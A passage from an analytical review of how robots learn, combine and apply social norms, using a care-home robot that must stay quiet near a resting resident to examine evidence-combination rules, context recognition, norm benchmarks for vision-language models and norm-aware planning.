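K is 0.4, so the rule divides the other three results by 0.6:

- forbidden: 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67
- optional: 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17
- uncommitted: 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17

Belief that vacuuming is forbidden is therefore 0.67. Its plausibility also includes the uncommitted mass, which brings it to 0.83.

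The night nurse meant that the robot mustn't vacuum at night, and the day nurse meant that it may vacuum by day, so they don't disagree. Each left out the time because it was obvious to her when she spoke. The robot stored both statements in one frame, so the calculation treated them as conflicting. If both nurses had mentioned the time, the robot would have two frames, with an interval of [0.8, 1] for "forbidden at night" and [0.5, 1] for "optional by day", and there would be no conflict.

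The combined result isn't much use either. Olson and Forbus's system accepts an answer when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. The midpoint for forbidden is 0.75 and the midpoint for optional is lower, so the robot would accept neither. It would accept only that vacuuming isn't required, which has a midpoint of about 0.92. That is true at every hour, so it doesn't help the robot decide when to vacuum.

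More testimony would make the robot more confident without correcting its mistake. Suppose a second night nurse and a second day nurse say the same things as their colleagues, and the robot trusts them equally. The interval for "forbidden" narrows to between 0.86 and 0.89, even though the robot has learned nothing about the time of day.

The same thing happens in Olson and Forbus's example about eating on the bus. A driver says that you may, two friends say that you shouldn't, a stranger says that you should, and a sign says that you can. Each statement gets a mass of 0.9, and together the five yield an interval of about 0.47 to 0.48 for optional and the same for impermissible. Olson and Forbus describe the system as becoming more confident as evidence arrives, and the intervals do get very narrow. But multiplying out the masses shows a conflict of about 0.998, and the rule hides nearly all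 of it by rescaling the remaining mass. A narrow interval can therefore hide a severe disagreement or a missing context. For example, the driver might have been thinking of a long journey and the friends of a crowded rush hour.

The obvious fix is to keep K and treat a high value as a warning. This would give the robot a reason to find out more before it switched on the vacuum cleaner, though it can't show what is missing, since K can also be high when people disagree outright.

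### Who said it, and when

Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), treats conflicting statements in more detail. For conflicts between people, it mainly adds a measure of how reliable each speaker is. For example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether people there must wear shoes in public. A friend whispers in the library that they don't have to. Later a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on his shoes. The friend's statement gets a mass of 0.9 on "not required", while the barista's gets only 0.3 on "obligatory" because he was under pressure. The conflict is 0.27, and the resulting interval for "not required" is 0.86 to 0.96.

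Olson also changes Dempster's rule in two ways. The hearer always keeps some doubt about each statement, so no single speaker can overrule everyone else, and hearing the same piece of testimony again adds nothing. The reliability scores are harder to justify. Olson suggests that hearers estimate them by asking how honest they would be in the speaker's position, but admits that an artificial agent without such experience would have no way to start estimating.

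Olson's notation records the circumstances in which a person spoke separately from the circumstances that the norm covers, but the theory uses the circumstances of speaking only to judge whether the speaker was sincere. Both nurses were sincere, so their statements would still conflict, even though one spoke at two in the morning and the other in the afternoon. It would be better to use this record to guess that each nurse was talking about conditions like those around her. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because someone can say at noon what the robot must do at night.

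### When one person says both

Olson gives a separate method for handling conflicting statements by a single person. It builds on Reiter's default logic, so later statements can override the robot's earlier conclusions. A prohibition also covers more specific actions, so if someone forbids cooking vegetables, cooking peppers is forbidden too. An obligation extends to more general actions, so a robot that must cook vegetables must cook. It doesn't extend to more specific ones, because a robot that must cook can do so without cooking peppers.

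Some apparent conflicts then disappear. "You must cook on Monday" is compatible with "Helping to cook in the morning is optional", since there are other ways to cook on Monday. If someone says "Do not cook vegetables" and later "You must help me cook vegetables", the robot should help the speaker but not cook vegetables by itself. When two statements directly contradict each other about the same action in the same context, the later one takes precedence. Olson reasons that the speaker must have changed her mind, or that the hearer inferred too much from her earlier statement.

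This is sensible if the contexts really are the same. But suppose one nurse works both shifts. At night she says, "Don't vacuum in the corridor," and the next afternoon she says, "You can vacuum in the corridor." Because neither frame includes a time, the permission cancels the prohibition, and the robot vacuums the following night. The method treats the permission as a change of mind, when she meant it only for the daytime. If she had said "at night" and "by day", the contexts wouldn't overlap and the robot would keep both norms.

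Olson tested a simplified version in SocialBot, a program that tells members of a university department about each other's tastes and follows their instructions about privacy. It responded correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered the kinds of conflict the method recognises. In one, Plato forbids it to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot refuses to tell him. The result supports the reasoning, but the researchers wrote the dialogues, and the instructions included the relevant details.

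SocialBot also treats anything without a permission as forbidden. Olson recommends forbidding sensitive acts by default, such as sharing personal information, and permitting harmless ones, such as sitting on a couch. Choosing a default for vacuuming is awkward, because forbidding it leaves the corridor dirty and permitting it may wake the residents.

The dissertation's sentence reader improves on the 2022 system by recognising times as well as places. It detected 48 of 50 sentences that stated norms and built a correct frame for each of the 48. When it finds neither a time nor a place, it still stores the norm as unconditional, meaning that the norm applies in every context.

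Olson designed the frames so that a speaker could fill in the context later, but the reader can't yet do this because it looks at one sentence at a time. In an example from the dissertation, Karli forbids the system to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, then later adds that she is fine with it if her son is asleep. Olson puts the son's sleep into the context slot of the original frame but leaves the evaluation as impermissible. The frame therefore forbids cooking the peppers when the son is asleep, which is the reverse of what Karli said. The context slot is for a condition under which the norm holds, but Karli's remark was an exception to the norm. A robot that receives a missing detail has to work out whether it is a condition or an exception.

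### Searching for the missing condition

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, took a more promising approach to instructions that leave things out. They gave a Baxter robot a system for learning what it mustn't do with other people's belongings. A typical norm is

forbid trash if ownedBy any

which means that the robot mustn't throw away anything that somebody owns. The system can express only prohibitions, and it allows whatever they don't cover.

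Tan and colleagues assume that people leave out conditions when they give instructions. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but almost never means that the robot should leave everyone's belongings alone. So the robot may narrow an instruction but doesn't widen it.

The robot decides how to narrow a stated norm by using a record of particular actions that people have allowed or forbidden on particular objects. When someone states a prohibition, the robot checks whether it would also forbid things that people have allowed. If so, the robot searches for extra conditions that exclude those cases and adds the narrower rule. If it can't find a good enough version, it doesn't add the rule. When someone states a permission, the robot narrows it in a similar way and then removes the permitted cases from the existing prohibitions.

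In the corridor example, this method would treat a contradiction as a sign that the rule lacks a condition, which Dempster's rule can't do. Suppose the robot remembers that staff have let it vacuum there on several afternoons, and then the night nurse says "Don't vacuum in the corridor". Taken literally, her instruction contradicts what happened on those afternoons. The program would look for a feature that distinguishes them from the present case, and might choose the time of day.

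The clash could instead mean that the robot has its facts wrong. Suppose it knows the norm about throwing things away, and someone stops it from binning a can that it thought nobody owned. There may be another rule about cans, or the can may have an owner. For the second possibility, the system uses Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

If ownership is the only reason the robot knows for forbidding the action, P(forbidden | owned) is 1 and P(forbidden) equals P(owned), so the robot concludes that the can certainly has an owner. The system chooses between explanations by a rule of thumb, looking for new rules only if more than 10% of people's instructions about particular objects contradict the rules it has. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to weigh rules and facts together, but they had no principled way to set each rule's probability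 in advance.

They tested the learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn one rule about throwing blocks away, one about picking them up and one about collecting them. The table shows how accurately the rules it learned predicted what was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

| What the robot knew about ownership | Told about all permissions | Told about half | Told about a quarter |
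|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| No learning, everything allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and a simulated teacher corrected it after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When it had to collect the blocks instead, it also made 6.3, compared with 8.75.

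These scores come from examples alone. Tan and colleagues expect the robot to do better when people also state the rules, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also found that when examples were few or ownership was uncertain, the robot often learned rules that meant something quite different from the real ones, because many rules fit a small set of cases. The corridor robot could likewise settle on a context other than the time of day.

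Spoken instruction appears only in a video of the real robot. When Baxter tries to throw away a red object, the object's owner says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot reclassifies the object as hers and then leaves the other red objects alone, because it predicts that they are hers too. Later it refuses a second person's request to throw one of the objects away, but obeys once he claims the object as exclusively his. Accepting such claims without checking them would be risky in a care home, where a visitor could have a resident's photographs thrown away by saying they were his own.

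The search can also find only conditions the robot can express. Tan and colleagues gave their robot terms for an object's owner, its colour, the area it is in and other things a robot can readily perceive. They left for future work norms that involve time, such as those about borrowing. "At night" would be easy to add, because a robot has a clock. "While I'm using it" and "when a resident is resting" are harder, because the robot would first need a way to detect use or rest.

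## How can a robot tell that a norm applies here and now?

Even if the robot has correctly stored the nurse's norm with the context "when a resident is resting", it still has to notice, without being told, each time a resident is resting. Malle and colleagues describe two ways a robot might do this and acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how people do it.

### Whole contexts or single features

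The first way is for the robot to identify the context it is in and then activate all the norms for that context. The robot collects features from what it perceives and what it already knows until one context is likely enough. For example, a lectern, rows of chairs and an audience facing the same way suggest a lecture. The robot then activates its norms for lectures, such as not interrupting and not walking in front of the speaker.

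The second way is to let single features activate norms directly. Malle and colleagues mention a chair, someone else's phone and someone giving a speech. The phone might activate a norm against picking it up, and the speech a norm against interrupting, without the robot deciding that it is at a lecture. This works if features that occur together collectively activate the right set of norms. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* had already explored two models of how contexts activate norms, and the 2019 paper leaves open which one is correct.

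A robot that goes by the type of situation would get a whole set of norms wrong at once if it mistook a wake for a party. A robot that relies on single features might instead sit on a chair in a museum because it associates chairs with sitting. It would also miss norms that nothing visible triggers. For example, if a room had no food in it, the robot would miss the rule against eating there.

For the nurse's norm, the second method looks more promising. Resting is something a person does, and it can happen in almost any room. If one resident dozes in the corner of a lounge while six others do seated exercises, deciding whether the lounge is a "resting context" won't help much. But the robot can't see resting as directly as it sees a chair, and has to infer it from signs such as closed eyes and a blanket. The first method recognises a context in the same way, so a robot would probably need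 both methods.

### Guesses that support each other

Malle and colleagues suggest that guesses about the context and about norms can constrain each other. A few salient objects or people activate some norms. If those norms occur together in only one context, the robot has a good hypothesis about where it is. It can then look for other features typical of that context and predict further norms that it can test by watching what people do.

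A lounge with 20 people and objects contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any of them might stand in a relation that matters. Malle and colleagues say that checking every possible relation would be computationally inefficient, so the robot needs some way to direct its attention, which should make the search much shorter.

It is less clear that the activated norms provide new evidence. If the robot thinks of the norm against interrupting only because it sees someone giving a speech, then counting both the speech and the norm as signs of a lecture counts the speech twice, and the robot becomes more confident without having learned anything. Other people's behaviour is better evidence, because they may have noticed something the robot hasn't. If two care assistants lower their voices as they pass a door, someone is probably asleep behind it.

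A limited domain also helps. Malle and colleagues give the examples of a nursing-home robot and a robot that clears tables in a cafeteria. Such a robot meets relatively few contexts, so its designers can list reliable signs of each one for it to look for, instead of having it scan everything. In a nursing home, the signs might include the rest hour on the timetable, a lowered bed rail or a card on the door. Designers would also know roughly how often residents rest at each hour, which the robot could use as a starting guess.

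### The library and the jogging path

The best-known human evidence comes from *The Silence of the Library* (2003), by the psychologists Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis. They showed people a picture of a library and told some of them they would visit it afterwards. Those who expected to visit recognised words related to silence faster. In another experiment, people who expected to visit read words aloud more softly. Malle and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the sight of a library triggers the norm of being quiet.

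The experiments don't show which of the two methods people use. A picture of a library contains bookshelves and reading desks, so people could have reacted to those features or to the library as a whole. The effect depended on what people expected to do next as well as on what they saw. A robot could similarly check the norms of places on its route and ignore those of places it is only looking at.

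The other evidence is the preliminary finding by Malle and colleagues that 95% of the norms people named for everyday scenes applied to only one scene. If norms are this specific, even one or two of them should nearly identify the context, which would make mutual constraint powerful. But the finding covers only prescriptions, and the 2019 paper reports it in two sentences, without the number of participants or scenes. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether two answers were the same norm. For example, "be quiet" in a library and "keep your voice down" in a hospital could count as one norm or two.

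The method may also exaggerate how specific norms are. When people are asked about a jogging path, they probably mention norms specific to jogging paths and leave out those that hold everywhere, such as not pushing people over. Even the nurse's norm of being quiet also applies in libraries, theatres and exam halls. So the 95% figure is better evidence about which norms come to mind in a scene than about which norms apply there.

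### Is Ada resting?

Since signs are rarely conclusive, a robot has to combine them and then decide how sure it needs to be. In this invented case, the robot is outside Ada's room with a noisy trolley. She is resting at this hour on 30% of days. The robot can see through the half-open door that her curtains are drawn and her television is on, but it can't see Ada.

| Sign | Probability if Ada is resting | Probability if she isn't |
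|---|---|---|
| Curtains drawn | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Television on | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The easiest way to combine these is with odds, which are the probability that she is resting divided by the probability that she isn't. Each sign multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities:

1. The starting odds are 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.
2. The curtains multiply them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which gives about 1.71.
3. The television multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which gives about 0.69.
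4. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.69 / 1.69 ≈ 0.41.

So Ada is probably not resting. Whether the robot should be quiet anyway depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that disturbing her while she rests is five times as bad as being quiet for no reason. If p is the probability that she is resting, the expected cost of making noise is 5p and the expected cost of silence is 1 − p. The robot should be quiet when

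5p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/6 ≈ 0.17

At a probability of 0.41, the robot should be quiet. It should have been quiet even before it looked, because the starting probability of 0.3 was already above the threshold. Looking into the room is therefore useful mainly because it might show that noise is fine. For instance, if the curtains were open and the television on, the probability would drop to about 0.04.

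The threshold changes with the task. If the robot had to tell Ada that her daughter was on the phone, needless silence would be a more serious mistake. If it were as serious as disturbing her, the threshold would be 0.5, and the robot should speak.

The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent, given whether Ada is resting. That may well be false, because people draw the curtains to keep the glare off a television. Suppose that when Ada isn't resting, this is her only reason for drawing them, so the television is on whenever they are drawn. The chance of seeing both signs when she isn't resting is then 0.2, while independence would give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the signs really are independent when she is resting, the probability that she is resting falls from 0.41 to about 0.26. That is still above the threshold of 0.17, so the robot should be quiet. But if disturbing her were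 only twice as bad as needless silence, the threshold would be about 0.33, and the robot should go ahead with its trolley. A robot that assumed independence would wrongly stay quiet, even if every number in its table were correct.

Other people's behaviour could help the robot tell whether Ada is resting. Suppose staff whisper outside her door 70% of the time when she is resting and 10% of the time when she isn't. If the robot hears whispering, the probability that she is resting rises from the original 0.41 to about 0.83.

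Someone has to decide what counts as "resting" before the robot can learn the probabilities. If dozing in front of the television counts, for example, then a probability of 0.2 is probably too low for the television.

### Too narrow or too wide

The robot might learn these probabilities from examples, which may not be representative. If it learned to recognize resting during night shifts, it would have seen people in bed in dark rooms. Its learned context would be too narrow to include Ada sleeping in an armchair at noon, so it would vacuum around her.

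If staff had labelled every resident who was lying or sitting still as resting, the robot would have learned too broad a context. It would stay quiet around someone reading a newspaper instead of greeting her. It would also stay quiet beside a resident who had collapsed, as it would under the ten-minute definition of resting.

The robot is more likely to hear about the first kind of mistake. Someone it has woken may complain, but a resident who never got a greeting has nothing to report. A robot that adjusted only after complaints would therefore become steadily quieter, and staff might take a long time to work out why it had stopped announcing lunch.

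A robot that stays quiet when it estimates a 0.41 probability that a person is resting will often be quiet around people who aren't, but it hasn't learned too wide a context. It is cautious because disturbing someone who is resting is worse than being quiet unnecessarily, and this caution doesn't change its estimate. If its task changes, it can use the same estimate with a different threshold. A robot that has learned too wide a context can't do this, because its estimate is wrong.

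### Pepper learns rooms

*What am I allowed to do here?* provides the clearest example of the first method on a real robot, a Pepper. Researchers drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, Pepper turned its head from side to side and recorded video for 20 seconds. A neural network trained on pictures of places converted the images into lists of numbers, which the program compared with those from rooms it had already learned. Pepper then announced the kind of room, or that it didn't recognise it, and a person typed in the correct answer.

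Pepper was right about four of the five places whose kind was new to it and four of the five whose kind it had seen before. This is a respectable result, since Pepper had seen at most one earlier example of each kind and the two bathrooms looked very different. But with only five places in each group, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

After each visit, Pepper could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was permitted to do something there. It chose at random from six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. The experimenter typed the answers, basing them on earlier studies of norms. With so few questions, some gaps remained, and Pepper never asked, for example, whether it might walk around in a kitchen. Limiting the questions makes sense because people would tire of answering them, but choosing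 them at random wastes some. The researchers left acting on the norms for future work, so the experiment tested only whether Pepper could recognise a room and store the answers.

The two libraries show the limits of learning norms by kind of room. The experimenter told Pepper that talking quietly wasn't permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second. Pepper stored this as uncertainty about libraries in general. That would be reasonable if people disagreed about libraries, but one library might have been a silent reading room and the other a place for group work. Pepper couldn't look for such a difference because its contexts were kinds of room.

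The same limit would matter more in a care home. This system barely distinguishes a bedroom where Ada is asleep from one where her grandchildren are visiting, so Pepper would learn one rule for both.

### Norms in first-person video

To tell more reliably whether a norm applies, a robot has to recognise what people are doing and how they relate to each other. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that there had been good progress in classifying objects, but that recognising relations that define contexts, such as "when this person in this role performs this action in this space", was "currently out of reach". Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have since improved this considerably but are still unreliable.

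*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 1,077 short videos that people recorded with cameras on their heads. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the wearer should do next, and the model also has to choose the best reason for its answer. In one video, someone's boot is stuck in the mud. The options include stepping into the mud to help, keeping a distance and offering encouragement, and taking another route. The best answer is to move to dry ground and let the person hold on while they free the boot.

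Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, chose both the right action and the right reason for 53.9% of the questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 27.8%, barely better than always picking the same option, so it was using information from the video. It often drew the right conclusion about situations that depend on who is doing what with whom. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 2019 claim, although the model still made far too many mistakes for anyone to rely on it.

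The team then read the models' explanations for 100 of the tasks. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to perception. For example, a model might see the scene correctly but choose an action that didn't suit it, or prioritize the wrong norm. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these percentages are rough.

A program described the new scene, looked up similar scenes in *EgoNormia* and showed GPT-4o the five closest matches with their norms. This raised GPT-4o's score on unseen questions from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. The procedure is close to the first method that Malle and colleagues described, since the program identifies the kind of situation and then retrieves norms for it.

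However, some of the test's answers are questionable. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the answers. The reviewers frequently disagreed with them, often because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a video of someone mowing a lawn, the *EgoNormia* answer was to rake up the clippings, while the reviewers thought the person should finish mowing the current strip. A model that gave this more sensible answer would have been marked wrong. The gap between models and people on *EgoNormia* may therefore be partly due to its answer key.

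Li and colleagues built a different test in which models must propose reasonable actions themselves and connect each one to reasons and visible facts. Annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of 190 clips, and the program scored how closely each model's answers matched the annotators'. GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models, scoring 0.42 for facts and 0.37 for actions when it had to lay out its reasoning in a fixed format. Most of the others also did better on facts than on actions. Qwen3-VL 30B, for instance, scored 0.40 for facts and 0.28 for actions.

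These scores are not percentages of competence, since even people scored low. When three people each named one action per clip for 30 of the clips, their average score against the reference actions was only 0.26, presumably because many reasonable actions were missing from the annotators' lists. The annotators themselves agreed less about the best action (0.61) than about the visible facts (0.82). A robot that recognises a situation correctly may therefore still face several acceptable choices.

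### Whose norm is it?

The context of a norm includes the agent's own role, which models have particular trouble with. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed models ordinary photographs of people in different roles and asked what someone at the camera's position should do next. Given a photograph of a baseball game taken from behind home plate, where the umpire stands, Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, as the batter in the picture was doing.

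GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, answered 66.1% of the 1,000 questions correctly. One person who answered 200 of them got 94.5% right. GPT-5.4 got 94.3% right when the correct answer was to watch or listen, but only 50.9% when it was to do something active. Many of the models' errors came from copying someone else in the picture. In a pilot on *EgoNormia* questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost nearly half its accuracy when one option was something another person in the scene was doing.

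A care-home robot could easily make this mistake. If it sees a nurse shake a resident's shoulder to wake her for her medicine, it might conclude that it should do the same. This also complicates the proposal to test guesses about norms by watching other people. Their behaviour shows the robot which norms it should follow only if the same norms apply to them and to the robot, and nurses may be allowed to do many things to residents that robots are not.

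### Seeing the scene but missing the norm

The tests so far ask a model what it should do, which prompts it to think about that question, but a working robot is usually busy with something else. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes. The models could complete each errand with or without breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention. To reach a place across the road, for example, a model could plan a route over the crosswalk or straight through the traffic.

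On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They never washed a dish after using it or returned a shared object. They followed the norm in 43.9% of trials when the instructions mentioned a broad category such as traffic rules, and in 63.8% when the instructions stated the exact rule. Compliance with the norm about private rooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3% when the instructions stated it. So the models failed to follow norms partly because their instructions hadn't mentioned them.

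Zhao and colleagues then compared several kinds of help for Gemini 3 Pro:

| What the model received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small model wrote from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
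| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description of the facts helped nearly as much as the rule itself, even though it didn't mention any norm. Gemini had evidently learned most of these norms already but failed to detect that something in the scene made them relevant. General norms retrieved from a database hardly helped, perhaps because they didn't fit the scene, though Zhao and colleagues didn't check this separately.

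This result can be reconciled with *EgoNormia*, which attributed failures to reasoning rather than perception, if models can see the objects in a scene but have trouble picking out the ones that matter. A person wrote the descriptions in *NormAct* and chose which facts to include. If a description mentions that a door leads to someone's private room, a reader who expects the details to be relevant will guess that the room's privacy matters. The descriptions therefore reduced the amount of reasoning the model had to do, as well as the amount of perception.

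A robot that knows the nurse's norm is between the models that got no help and those that got the exact rule. It has the rule, and most of the models' trials without help show that this is a real advantage. But it received the rule days ago, along with many others, and nobody reminds it outside Ada's door that this one applies. *NormAct* gave the models the right rule at the right moment, and they still broke it in more than a third of trials. They also only had to write a plan from a still view of a simulated scene, without the noise and clutter of a real building. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

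Malle and colleagues also worried that some relations take time to recognise, a problem these tests barely address. *EgoGapBench* uses single photographs, *NormAct* uses still views, and the models in *NoRA* saw frames from about five seconds of video. *EgoNormia* left out the sound. Five seconds is often enough to see that someone is stuck in the mud, but it is much harder to tell in five silent seconds whether Ada has fallen asleep or has only closed her eyes. A robot that could wait by the door, and was quiet enough to hear her breathing, would have a better chance.

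## How does a robot choose the right form of the action?

Suppose the robot has correctly concluded that Ada is asleep in her room. It is in the corridor outside with its vacuum cleaner running, it has lunch trays to collect, and a visitor has just asked it the way to the lift. It knows it must be quiet, but it still has to decide what that means for its motors, voice and chores. Malle and colleagues call this selecting the specific form of A.

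### What an action word leaves open

An action word can leave at least five kinds of detail unspecified. The table compares the nurse's norm with another that a care home might have.

| Detail | "Be quiet" | "Knock before you enter" |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Should the robot whisper to the visitor or point to the lift? | Should it tap on the door or play a knocking sound? |
| Degree | How loud may its motors be? | How hard should it knock? |
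| Timing | Must it stop vacuuming at once, or may it finish the patch it is on? | How long should it wait before it opens the door? |
| Target | Does the norm cover the clatter of trays as well as its voice and motors? | Does it cover bathroom doors, or the curtain round a bed? |
| Act or outcome | Is it enough to make no noise, or must the robot keep the corridor quiet? | Is it enough to knock, or must the resident have heard? |

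The right action can reverse depending on whether a norm applies to the robot's act or to the outcome. Suppose music is coming from the day room, and the day-room door squeaks. If the norm covers only the robot's own noise, closing the door violates the norm. If the norm requires a quiet corridor, the robot should close the door, and it would violate the norm by standing silently beside it.

The details also affect each other. A robot that drives slowly makes less noise but spends longer outside Ada's door. But some open details don't matter. Whispering and pointing both leave Ada asleep, so the robot may do either. How freely it may choose depends on the kind of norm.

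### Prescriptions and prohibitions

A robot can obey a prescription by doing one suitable act on each occasion, but to obey a prohibition it has to avoid every act of the forbidden kind. If it interprets the action too narrowly, it can therefore still obey a prescription but may violate a prohibition. If it interprets the action too broadly, it can still obey a prohibition but may choose an act that doesn't fulfill a prescription.

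Let A be the set of acts that the norm covers, and R the set that the robot thinks it covers. Under a prescription, the robot picks an act from R. If R is too narrow but lies inside A, any act it picks will be right. Under a prohibition, the robot avoids every act in R, but if R leaves out some of the acts in A, the robot may eventually do one of those.

| Norm | The robot understands the action too narrowly | The robot understands the action too widely |
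|---|---|---|
| Prescription: "Greet residents in the morning" | It counts only saying "good morning" as a greeting. It says this and obeys the norm. | It counts flashing its lights as a greeting. It flashes them and breaks the norm. |
| Prohibition: "Don't move residents' belongings" | It counts only lifting as moving. It pushes a handbag aside with its base and breaks the norm. | It counts brushing against a curtain as moving it. It obeys the norm but won't go near the window to let in some air. |

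A robot can understand a permission too narrowly or too widely, just as it can a prescription. If its understanding is too narrow, it misses some opportunities, and if it is too wide, the robot does things that nobody has allowed.

This asymmetry doesn't always hold. A narrow understanding of a prescription fails when the one form the robot knows won't work, such as saying "good morning" to a deaf resident. A wide understanding does no harm if the robot happens to pick a good form. Still, the asymmetry suggests a sensible default for a robot that is unsure: carry out prescriptions in the most typical way and read prohibitions broadly. Reading prohibitions broadly can cause serious harm, though. A robot that reads a rule against touching residents as broadly as possible won't steady someone who is about to fall.

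"Be quiet" is phrased as a prescription but works mostly like a prohibition. The robot has to avoid every noisy act for as long as Ada sleeps, so one quiet act isn't enough. Not talking is probably the most typical way of being quiet, but a robot that stopped talking and kept vacuuming would wake her.

The recipe programs are also of limited use for prohibitions. They fill in a missing tool or container with the most probable one, which suits an action the robot has to perform once. To follow a prohibition, the robot also has to recognise improbable ways of doing the forbidden thing.

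### Norms in a plan

In a robot's planner, prescriptions set goals and prohibitions stop them. Malle and colleagues add that stronger normative demand should give a goal higher priority. They warn that the obvious method of enforcing prohibitions, comparing every action in every possible plan with every norm, could quickly lead to a "computational explosion".

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at each step, plans six steps ahead and knows 200 norms. It has 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,110 partial plans to consider. Comparing the last action of each with every norm takes about 222 million comparisons. If only ten norms are relevant to the context, the number falls to about 11 million, but planning two steps further raises it to 1.1 billion.

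A planner can save work by dropping a forbidden action as soon as it finds one, because this removes every plan that would have continued from that action. If the norms ruled out half of the actions at each step, the robot would need only about 7.8 million comparisons, even with all 200 norms. A computer can make that many simple comparisons quickly. The number becomes a serious problem when each comparison takes judgement, such as predicting whether the sound of stacking trays will carry into Ada's room.

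Besides keeping the robot to a few contexts, Malle and colleagues suggest letting the prescriptions for the current context guide most of its planning. They reason that these are few, and safe to pursue if the robot has activated the right ones. If a goal doesn't match any of them, the robot could ask about it. This would keep the robot from adopting strange goals, but it wouldn't determine the form of the action. Bringing a resident her medicine is a good goal, but the robot could pursue it by rattling a trolley past Ada's door. Prohibitions often concern how an agent does something it is supposed to do, so the planner has to check individual steps as well as goals against them.

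Sridharan and Meadows (2018), in *Knowledge Representation and Interactive Learning of Domain Knowledge for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a planner that can make such checks. Its rules say when an action is impossible, and they allow for exceptions. In their simulated office, for example, a robot with a pneumatic arm can't serve a brittle object. Their rules are about what robots and objects are suited for, but a care home could write a prohibition in much the same form:

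impossible vacuum(L) if near(L, R), resting(R), not permitted(vacuum(L))

L is a location and R is a resident. The last condition works like an exception in Reiter's default logic, so staff can allow vacuuming after a glass breaks without rewriting the rule.

This planner treats every violation as equally impossible, so if every route to the resident who needs her medicine passes someone who is asleep, it finds no plan at all. Malle and colleagues point to an algorithm that instead gives each violation a penalty, which rises with the strength of the norm and with how long the violation lasts. A robot using this algorithm would still deliver the medicine. If its trolley were too loud at any speed, it would also incur a smaller penalty by passing Ada's door quickly than by passing it slowly.

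### How to hand over a knife

An instruction can also specify the form an action should take for a particular purpose. In *Learning Cognitive Affordances for Objects from Natural Language Instruction*, Sarathy, Oosterveld and colleagues (2018) taught a robot to hold a knife by the handle when picking it up and by the blade when passing it to someone. The robot needs this rule because its grasping software generates many possible grips all over the knife, and the firmest may well be on the handle.

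Each rule has the form

f ∧ c ⇒[α, β] a

where f is something the robot can perceive, c is the context and a is the action with its restrictions. The interval expresses how certain the rule is. After hearing "To pass a knife grab the knife by the blade", the robot stores

knife(K) ∧ context(pass) ⇒[0.95, 1] graspObject(knife(K), blade(P), partOf(P, K))

The figure 0.95 is a preset value for a speaker whom the robot trusts.

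The robot's script for passing something consists of smaller actions, such as finding the object and grasping it. Before each of these, the robot looks up the relevant rules, searches the scene for the features they mention and works out what restrictions follow. If someone says "Pass me something used for cutting", it first uses a rule about what knives are for to find the knife. It then has two rules about grasping, but only one is for passing, and that rule limits it to grips on the blade.

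Sarathy and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight household objects, including a mug, a hammer and a shoe. They taught the robot 32 rules, then gave it 15 commands in each of ten scenes. They repeated the test with the objects' uses ranked in reverse, so that a shoe became the best container and a mug the worst. The robot chose the right object and grip every time in both versions.

Sarathy and colleagues expected a perfect score, since the simulation had no sensor noise and the rules had clearly different levels of certainty. The reversed version is more informative because it shows that the robot follows whatever it has been told, and has no common sense with which to judge that a shoe is a poor thing to drink from. They also demonstrated the method on a real PR2 robot in an uncut video.

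The knife rule specifies where to grasp the knife, but not how fast to move it towards the person or when to let go. It also covers only knives, so a robot that has learned it has learned nothing about passing a screwdriver. Sarathy and colleagues left extending the rule to other tools for future work. In terms of the asymmetry, the rule is too narrow, and the robot could hurt someone with the next sharp tool it passes.

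### From four garments to a rule

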